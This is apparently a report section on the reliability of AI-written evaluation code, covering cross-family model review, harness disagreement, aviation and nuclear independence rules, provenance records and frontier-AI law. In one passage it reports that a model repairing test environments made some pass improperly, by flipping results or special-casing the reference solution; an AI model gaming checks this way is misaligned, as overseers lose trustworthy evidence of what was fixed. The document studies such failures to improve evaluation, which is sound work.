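Much of the damage came from unnecessary rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution with a new design that failed. A developer could reduce this risk with a harness that requires the reviewer to supply an input the code handles wrongly, and allows changes only after confirming the failure.

One of Opus 4.7's fixes removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluation software from reading GPT-5.5's answer, without changing the program's logic. A reviewer from another model family can therefore raise a score by making an answer readable to the evaluation software, which hides a fault in that software.

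### Ten agents judging finished work

Cuadron and Gupta tested newer reviewers with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 sequences of 20 coding requests from 140 Python projects. Each request builds on the code the agent wrote for earlier ones. In the review experiment, ten models judged 1,090 incorrect and 1,090 correct implementations without knowing who had written them. The models could write and run their own tests.

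The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict reviewers, all GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Agents had submitted all the wrong implementations as finished, so obvious mistakes were probably rare, and reviewers might do better on rough drafts.

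Lu and colleagues' verifier gain is a useful measure for such results. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share that were correct before review. Suppose 90% of the functions in a harness are correct. At the rates in BOBA-Bench, 91.5% of the functions that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted would be correct, a gain of 1.5 points. GPT-6 Astra's gain would be 0.3 points, even though it would reject 58% of the correct functions.

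The GPT reviewers were much more lenient toward their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far less of their own correct work (14% to 34%, against 45% to 61% for other models'), so they seem to have favored familiar code whether or not it was right. A GPT model reviewing another company's harness would therefore find more of its faults, but mainly because it would object to more of the code, including correct code.

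### When family matters and when strength does

In a study of 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that verifier gain was highest when the reviewer came from another family and lowest when a model checked its own solutions. The gain fell as the two models' solutions became more alike. It was also higher for mathematics and logic than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A reviewer that hasn't learned the rule for century years can't correct the calendar question's reference answer, even if a different company trained it.

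A strong model can find another model's work harder to check than its own. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's answers than in any other model's. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker reviewer, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' answers. A developer who picks an outside model only because it is different may therefore get a reviewer that approves nearly everything.

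A reviewer from a different model family seems most useful when it is about as strong as the author model and the mistake comes from a habit or factual error found only in the author model's family. The reviewer's strength matters more than its family when the work is hard for every model, or when the reviewer can rewrite it. For ordinary bugs, a strong model from the same family is probably a better choice than a weak model from another. But none of these experiments counted shared errors separately from other bugs, and a weak model from another family might still catch a few that the author model's whole family would miss.

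### One message from outside

A reliable external signal helped more than review by another model. In BOBA-Bench, agents working alone completed an average of 51% of the 20-request sequences. Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and gave it one chance to repair the code. Completion rose to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The repairs also increased the share of sequences in which a later change broke a previously passing test, by 3 to 9 points.

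Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the message itself caused the improvement. More detailed messages helped more. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

The signal came from hidden tests written by human developers, so it was correct far more often than a model reviewer would be. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta added false alarms. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict GPT reviewers rejected about half of correct work and also accepted 40% to 55% of wrong work, so replacing the hidden tests with one of them would probably remove most of the benefit. For a harness, a few reference answers that a person has worked out by hand would be closer to the hidden tests.

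### Three families that had to agree

BOBA-Bench is also an example of mixed review. Claude models used the developers' tests to write almost all of its specifications, which tell an agent what to build. GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then checked whether each specification contained everything an engineer would need to pass those tests. Cuadron and Gupta kept a specification only if all three accepted exactly the same text.

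The three models immediately agreed on 4,989 of 6,688 specifications (74.6%). GPT-5.6 and then Fable 5 rewrote most of the others, and all three reviewed each new version in fresh sessions. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 62 that remained in dispute.

GPT-5.6 rejected 21.5% of the specifications, compared with 12.0% for Fable 5 and 10.6% for GLM-5.2. At least one reviewer objected to 25.4% of the specifications, and GPT-5.6 alone would have flagged about 85% of those. But it also rejected 41% of correct code in the review experiment, so its higher rejection rate doesn't show that it was the best reviewer.

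Unanimity can't reveal a mistake that all three models make. The models also saw the same hidden tests as the specification writers, so if a test was wrong, a specification that repeated the mistake would look complete. People have not yet checked a sample of the verdicts, though Cuadron and Gupta have planned such a review.

They did check whether the rewritten specifications favored models from the reviewers' own families, and found almost no advantage. The estimates were −1.0 and +0.8 points in two versions of the benchmark. But the comparison is weak because only one of the ten main models, Kimi K3, came from outside those families.

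A more direct warning came from the software around the tests. GPT-5.6 repaired 167 faulty test environments, and the project accepted a repair if the developers' own solutions then passed the hidden tests. A later audit found that some repaired environments met this condition improperly, either by changing a passing result to a failing one so that a test would appear to fail before the correct change, or by treating the developers' solution as a special case. The acceptance check had run inside the environment it was checking. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 suspect environments and moved the check to a separate one. Agreement between reviewers on the specifications could not have revealed these shortcuts in the AI-written evaluation code.

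*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between two model families. Claude Opus 5 wrote programs that each broke one requirement of a specification. A program stayed in the benchmark only if it passed the project's original tests, behaved differently from the correct program, and GPT-5.6-Sol judged in at least two of three votes that it broke the requirement. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 finished tasks and confirmed 98% of them. This is good evidence that most accepted tasks are sound, but it doesn't show how many sound ones GPT-5.6-Sol rejected.

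### Two harnesses for one test

A developer can also have models from two companies each write a parser and a grader, run both versions on the same saved outputs, and compare the verdicts. A person then reads the answers on which the verdicts differ. The main weakness of majority voting was that it rarely improved much on a single good model. This method avoids that weakness because the person can side with either version or with neither.

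If the only possible verdicts are pass and fail, two harnesses that are both wrong about an answer always give the same verdict. Suppose each harness gives the wrong verdict on 5% of 1,000 answers. The formula for two checkers then gives these results.

| Correlation between their errors | Answers on which they differ | Answers both misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 29 | 36 |
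| 1 | 0 | 50 |

Few disagreements can therefore be a bad sign. Two harnesses that each misjudge only 1.45% of answers, with unrelated errors, would also differ on about 29 answers, but they would almost never be wrong together. The number of disagreements alone can't distinguish this pair from the pair with a correlation of 0.7.

Reading through the disagreements can be quick. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a rule-based grader and a small language model disagreed on only 25 of 1,069 mathematics results. The developer should also rerun each harness before attributing a disagreement to who wrote the harnesses. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran the original grading code on saved outputs from five models, and 2 to 9 recorded passes per model became failures.

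The errors that the comparison catches depend on which models' outputs the developer uses. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, scored five models on MMAD, a benchmark about inspecting industrial parts, with both the official harness and their own code. The verdicts matched for four models, and the score differed by 0.2 points for the fifth. The official harness kept the last answer letter in a response, while their code kept the first. On a reasoning model that repeated the options before answering, this difference changed the score by 9.5 points. A developer who had compared the harnesses only on the first five models would have considered this difference harmless.

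Separately written harnesses can also share a bad default. Hasan and Lwowski found three benchmarks from different teams that match an unreadable answer to the option with the most similar spelling, even if the resemblance is slight. On MMAD, people read 110 answers without a clear option letter and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet this rule marked 72% as correct. A stricter rule that failed all 110 would have rejected the 17% that gave the right answer in words. Evaluators can therefore use disagreements between these two rules to find answers to read, but they can't tell from the disagreements alone which rule to keep.

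Comparing average scores is a weaker check than comparing individual verdicts, because a false pass on one task can cancel a false fail on another. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, moved more than 80 benchmarks to a common harness. They checked the new versions by reviewing the code and comparing average scores with the old versions. People later rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In four tasks from one benchmark, the new harness never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out. In another task, the tests required exact message formats that were not in the instructions. Comparing individual verdicts would also miss this fault, because a faithful copy of the task reproduces it.

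The two author models should therefore share as little as possible. In SpecGuardBench, four coding agents wrote checks for a specification after seeing an example program. When the example broke the specification, the share of tasks with faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points for every agent. Two harnesses written from the same faulty example could easily agree because they share its error. The calendar question has the same problem if both harnesses use the same task file, with its reference answer of 2,922. Comparing the harnesses would reveal that mistake only if each author model worked out its own reference answer and at least one applied the rule for 1900.

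To find errors that both harnesses make, someone has to read answers on which they agree. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, about 3.7% of the verdicts on those answers are wrong. A person who reads 80 of the answers at random and recognizes every error has a 95% chance of finding at least one. With the pair of accurate harnesses, a sample of 80 would almost certainly contain no errors.

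## Independence and provenance requirements

Software errors in aircraft and nuclear plants can kill people, so regulators have long had rules on who may check the software and what supposedly separate systems may share. These rules address the same kind of common-mode error that AI-written evaluation code can introduce, and they are more specific than anything that exists for AI evaluation. They weren't designed for language models, though, and no AI developer has to follow them when testing one.

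### Separate people and qualified tools in aviation

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recognizes it as one acceptable way to meet the safety rules. The standard sorts software into levels from A to E by how much harm a failure could do. Each level has a list of objectives, and developers must meet some of them "with independence", meaning the people who verify a piece of software didn't develop it. The table shows the counts from *DO-178C Guidance*, a web page by the software testing company Rapita Systems.

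| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but 25 more that require independence. Much of the extra work for the most critical software is therefore having other people check it. A similar scale for harnesses would require little for a benchmark used in advertising and much more for a test used to rule out a dangerous ability.

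The rule requires different people to write and verify the code, which is not enough when a model does the work. If one engineer has Claude write a parser and another has Claude verify it, they satisfy the rule even though the same model did both jobs. A harness would need a stricter rule that applies to models as well as people.

A companion standard, DO-330, covers software tools. Developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it works. The strictest of the five qualification levels is TQL-1. According to the FAA's table, a tool that generates level A software needs TQL-1, because it could introduce an error into the aircraft. A tool that only checks software can miss an error but can't introduce one, so it never needs a level stricter than TQL-4.

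The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) explains what independence means for the tools themselves. The forum is a user group, and its paper isn't official guidance. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the people who write the test cases for an installed tool should not be the people who developed it. If the parser for the calendar question had been such a tool, someone other than its author would have chosen the test examples, and might have included a number with a comma.

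However, a grader resembles a checking tool, so this rule wouldn't cover it at TQL-4 or TQL-5. But if the developer also trains a model on work that the grader accepts, a false pass can shape the model's behavior, which makes the grader more like a tool that generates code. A developer who uses one grader for both evaluation and training should probably hold it to the stricter standard.

The FAA circular also calls for a new analysis whenever a tool or its operating environment changes. The equivalent for a harness would be a new analysis whenever its code or the machines it runs on change. Such an analysis could have caught the processor mix-up in Anthropic's speed tests.

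A model that writes evaluation code is also a tool, so rules for qualifying tools could apply to it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed in a 2026 discussion paper that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the proposal, an organization that relies on the output for a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For an evaluation harness, this would mean either checking all of the model's code or qualifying the model. Engineers now merge so much code that they will struggle to check it all. Qualifying the model would mean measuring how often it makes mistakes in evaluation code, and repeating the measurement for each new version.

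More detailed rules for AI tools are being developed. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324, planned for the end of 2026.

### Diversity in nuclear control systems

A nuclear plant has several copies of its most important safety systems, so that one can fail without causing an accident. A design mistake in the software defeats this redundancy because every copy contains it. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) to judge whether an applicant has dealt with such common-cause failures. The applicant must look for them and show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate each one, or that the risk isn't significant. If it can't, it must provide a diverse backup and document why the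 same failure is unlikely to affect the backup.

The backup can be a different kind of system or an operator acting by hand. The control room must normally also have displays and manual controls independent of the digital system. In an evaluation, the nearest equivalent is a person who reads the model's raw outputs without using the harness's parser.

An applicant can also rule out a common-cause failure by building enough diversity into the digital system. The diverse parts must not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could disable a safety function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all the parts. The restriction on shared tools is the closest these documents come to a rule about author models. If a coding agent counts as an engineering tool, two graders written with the same agent would not be diverse, even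 if different companies commissioned them.

Another way to rule out a failure is exhaustive testing, which must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. This is impossible for a parser that reads free text, but feasible for some small parts of a harness. For example, a function that combines four trials, each of which can pass, fail or crash, has only 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so a developer could check every result against a table written by hand.

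The NRC staff consider that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely common-cause failures are. The analysis therefore assumes that one has happened and works out the consequences. The method dates from 1994. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, describes it in several steps:

1. Divide the system into blocks, choosing them so that a fault inside one doesn't spread to the inside of another.
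2. Decide which blocks are so alike that they could fail together, and treat them as identical.
3. Assume that all identical blocks fail at once and produce the most harmful output that is credible.
4. Check whether the rest of the plant still keeps the consequences within limits.

AI developers could apply this method now, even though nobody has measured how often shared errors occur in harnesses. Suppose a model shows no sign of a dangerous ability on three tests, and one author model wrote all three parsers. The developer would assume that all three parsers had rejected correct answers and set aside the three results. The conclusion that the model lacks the ability holds if the remaining evidence, such as a trial with human participants and another organization's test, still supports it. If no evidence remains, the developer needs evidence of another kind.

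The NRC requires a detailed assessment for the most important systems, but not for minor ones whose failure couldn't do serious harm. When systems are connected, the most important one determines how strictly all of them are assessed. By the same logic, a parser used in both an advertising benchmark and a safety test should meet the safety test's standard.

### Which differences count

Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the original method doesn't concern AI.

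| Kind | Example in a reactor | Possible equivalent in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analog and digital systems | Human graders and grading code |
| Equipment | Computers with different processors | Different machines and agent software |
| Functional | Inserting control rods and injecting boron | An automated test and a trial with people |
| Human | Different companies or teams | Different organizations or engineers |
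| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux | An agent's closing message and the database |
| Software | Different algorithms | Parsers with different logic |

An author model doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It does the work of a programmer, but many companies can buy the same model, just as they can buy the same computer chip. Preckshot warns that equipment from different manufacturers isn't necessarily diverse, because the manufacturers may use the same chips. In extreme cases, two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. The three coding tools in *VibeCheck* that all ran the same model are a close parallel.

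The method also ranks the differences within each kind. For equipment, two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above the same design from two manufacturers. For an agent that books flights, this suggests pairing a grader that reads the closing message with one that checks the database, even if Claude writes both. That pair might protect better than two message-reading graders, one written by Claude and one by GPT-5.5. For software, a different programming language ranks last. In the contest experiments described earlier, changing the language also made less difference than changing the model.

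Preckshot adds that diversity and quality are separate. A company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee a diverse system, but also many basic errors that an experienced company would avoid. Using a weak model from another family to write evaluation code has the same drawback.

These rankings seem to rest mainly on engineering judgment. One of the few experiments Preckshot cites on software diversity is Knight and Leveson's, and he describes the data as very sparse. The rankings are a sensible starting point for harnesses, but they can't replace measuring how often two particular models make the same mistakes.

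### What evaluation reports record

Applying rules like these to an AI evaluation requires knowing who or what wrote the harness, but two recent reporting formats don't include this information.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published scores and shows what is missing from each report. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that developers would publish with each model.

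| Information | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation library and its version | Yes | No |
| Whether the developer or an outsider ran the test | Yes | No |
| Metric used for the score | Yes | Yes |
| Person or model that wrote the harness | No | No |

Reuel and colleagues' provenance category covers who reported a score, but not who wrote the code behind it. A reader could use a public library's name and version to look up its change history, but a developer may enter "unknown" for the version. A separate field describes how the benchmark's data was annotated, which might reveal that a model wrote the reference answers.

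Both formats allow additional information. The evaluation library section of Evaluation Cards accepts any extra entries, so a developer could already add the name of the author model. The format by Dhar and colleagues has free-text footnotes, but it leaves out most technical details because its designers think developers neglect long forms.

An optional field for naming the model that wrote the evaluation code would probably stay empty. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked basic information needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length, which can change a score by tens of points, was missing from 95.6%. Results on agent benchmarks never included the evaluation plan or the limits on each run. When a developer and an outside group both reported on the same model and benchmark,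 the developers filled in an average of 0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the outside groups.

Reports from a second organization could reveal some harness errors even without such a field, but they are rare. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In 51.9% of the 181 groups of scores from several organizations, the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Such a difference is a good reason to compare the harnesses. Agreement is less informative, because the organizations may have used the same library.

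Evaluation Cards also uses a language model to draft its descriptions of benchmarks, and a second program flags statements that the sources may not support. Some check of this kind is necessary, since Song couldn't verify records that a Claude session had transcribed.

### Recording who wrote each change

A provenance record states which person or model wrote, changed and approved each part of the evaluation code. An entry for the parser in the calendar example might look like this:

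```
Change:      accept commas in numbers
Written by:  Claude Opus 4.5
Tests by:    a person, using outputs from four models
Reviewed by: GPT-5.5, then a person
Used for:    calendar questions, unit conversions
```

The Linux kernel's documentation already asks contributors who use AI assistants to name the tool and model version in a line attached to the change. Public evaluation repositories could adopt the same practice. It is unclear how many of them have any rule on AI-written contributions.

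Such a record is most useful after someone finds a mistake. If a grader written by Opus 4.5 turns out to treat 1900 as a leap year, the developer can search for other date calculations by the same model instead of checking every date calculation. Over time, records from ordinary work could also supply data for the table of authors and subjects described earlier, so researchers wouldn't have to run the whole experiment.

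The provenance record can show where two components might share a mistake, but not whether the mistake exists. It will also be incomplete if engineers paste in code from a chat window or rewrite half of what a model produced. The coding software should create the entries automatically, because a model or a busy engineer may describe the work inaccurately. Keeping the record would add little overhead, so it is the easiest of the possible requirements to adopt.

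### Freezing the code and changing the author

A developer could also freeze the evaluation code before training a successor. The successor then couldn't influence its own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 could, because it helped debug the code used to evaluate it. But the shared errors would remain, because an earlier model in the same family would still have written the code.

Freezing preserves ordinary bugs as well. A strict freeze would have prevented Anthropic from correcting its speed tests. A more practical rule would allow corrections but require the developer to log each one and report scores from both versions. If only the parser or grader has changed, the developer can run both versions on saved outputs, including those of older models, without running the models again. A change to the machines or the agent's tools requires new runs.

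The developer can prove that it kept to the freeze without publishing the tests, which would lose their value if they leaked into training data. Before training, it publishes a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the files. Changing even one character of the files produces a different hash. An auditor who later receives the files computes the hash again and compares the two. A match shows that the code has not changed, but the code could still contain errors.

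The nearest equivalent in current reporting is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run a test. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark.

A third possible requirement is that the author model must come from a different family than the subject. Gringras proposed a similar rule for a repeat of *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The rule makes sense for a safety test of a single model if the other author is about as capable. In a comparison between companies, it could move the advantage from one company to another. If GPT-5.5 writes a test that compares Claude with GPT models, any shared errors may favor the GPT models. It would be fairer to use authors from several families and publish a separate score for each author's version.

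Secrecy is a serious obstacle, because a developer that wanted a rival's model to write a test for dangerous abilities would normally have to send the rival confidential material. The developer could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, but that model may be weaker. It could also apply the rule only to the parser and the defaults for missing answers, which reveal little about the tasks. People could then work out a sample of the reference answers. At ten minutes each, 100 answers would take about 17 hours, and paying for that time would cost little compared with training and testing a leading model.

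### What the law requires

Current laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, mostly concern disclosure and outside evaluation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments and state how much third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require third-party involvement, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. It also has no rule on separate people or tools.

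The law also lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A provenance record could follow the same pattern. For example, a company could state that a Claude model wrote the parser without publishing the parser's code.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it doesn't require an annual independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 does, starting in 2028. The auditing organization must be independent of the developer, but it could meet this condition and still rely on the developer's models or harness.

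The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Besides running their own tests for systemic risks, signatories must normally have qualified outside evaluators test for them too, and the independence required of these evaluators is again organizational. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if they look for suitable evaluators and can't find any.

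The code's reporting rules could reveal some harness errors. Signatories must describe to the EU's AI Office how they score their evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can request more. But in the parser example, where missing reference answers gave the successor three false passes in 100 questions, five random samples would include any of the three only 14% of the time. The comma error probably wouldn't show up in a report on the successor alone.

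The draft federal bills in the United States would give the government a larger role. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. These evaluators would not work for the developer, but they too could use its models to write their tests.

SB 53 and the EU code don't mention AI-written evaluation code, and none of the duties described here depends on whether a person or a model wrote a test. Changing this wouldn't necessarily require new laws. California already requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess risks, so a developer could include its rules on author models there. An auditor in Illinois could ask for a provenance record.

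### Auditors who use the same models

Outside auditors use AI too. An auditor who wants a good parser quickly will probably ask one of the best coding models to write it, and that model may belong to the same family as the one under audit. The audit could then repeat the developer's mistakes even though a separate organization ran it. The NRC's condition on shared engineering tools covers this situation, but a rule that only separates organizations doesn't.

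Requiring auditors to use another family's models would help, but perhaps only a little. Suppose the developer's harness and the auditor's each miss 10% of the errors they should catch. Under the formula for two checkers, with the correlations reported earlier for models' answers and judgments, both harnesses miss 4.2% to 5.8% of the errors if one family wrote them and 3.3% to 5.1% if different families did. Switching families reduces these joint misses by 4% to 30%, depending on the study. If the harnesses' misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1% of the errors. These correlations come from other tasks, so the figures for evaluation code could be quite different.

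As with review by a second model, giving the auditor different information would probably help more than having it use a different model family. The auditor could test its parser on raw outputs from several families and work out some reference answers by hand. It should also keep its own provenance record, so that readers can see which models both sides used.

Shared software needs the same attention as shared models. A public tool such as Petri saves work and lets many people find its bugs, but a mistake in it could affect the results of both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, whoever wrote the code. For the most important conclusions, an auditor could run a few of the tests with separate software.

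Outside audits are still worth having when the auditor and the developer use some of the same tools, because the auditor has less reason to overlook a bad result. But an audit costs far more than logging which models wrote the code or working out a set of answers by hand, so a developer that pays for an audit has little reason to skip these cheaper checks.
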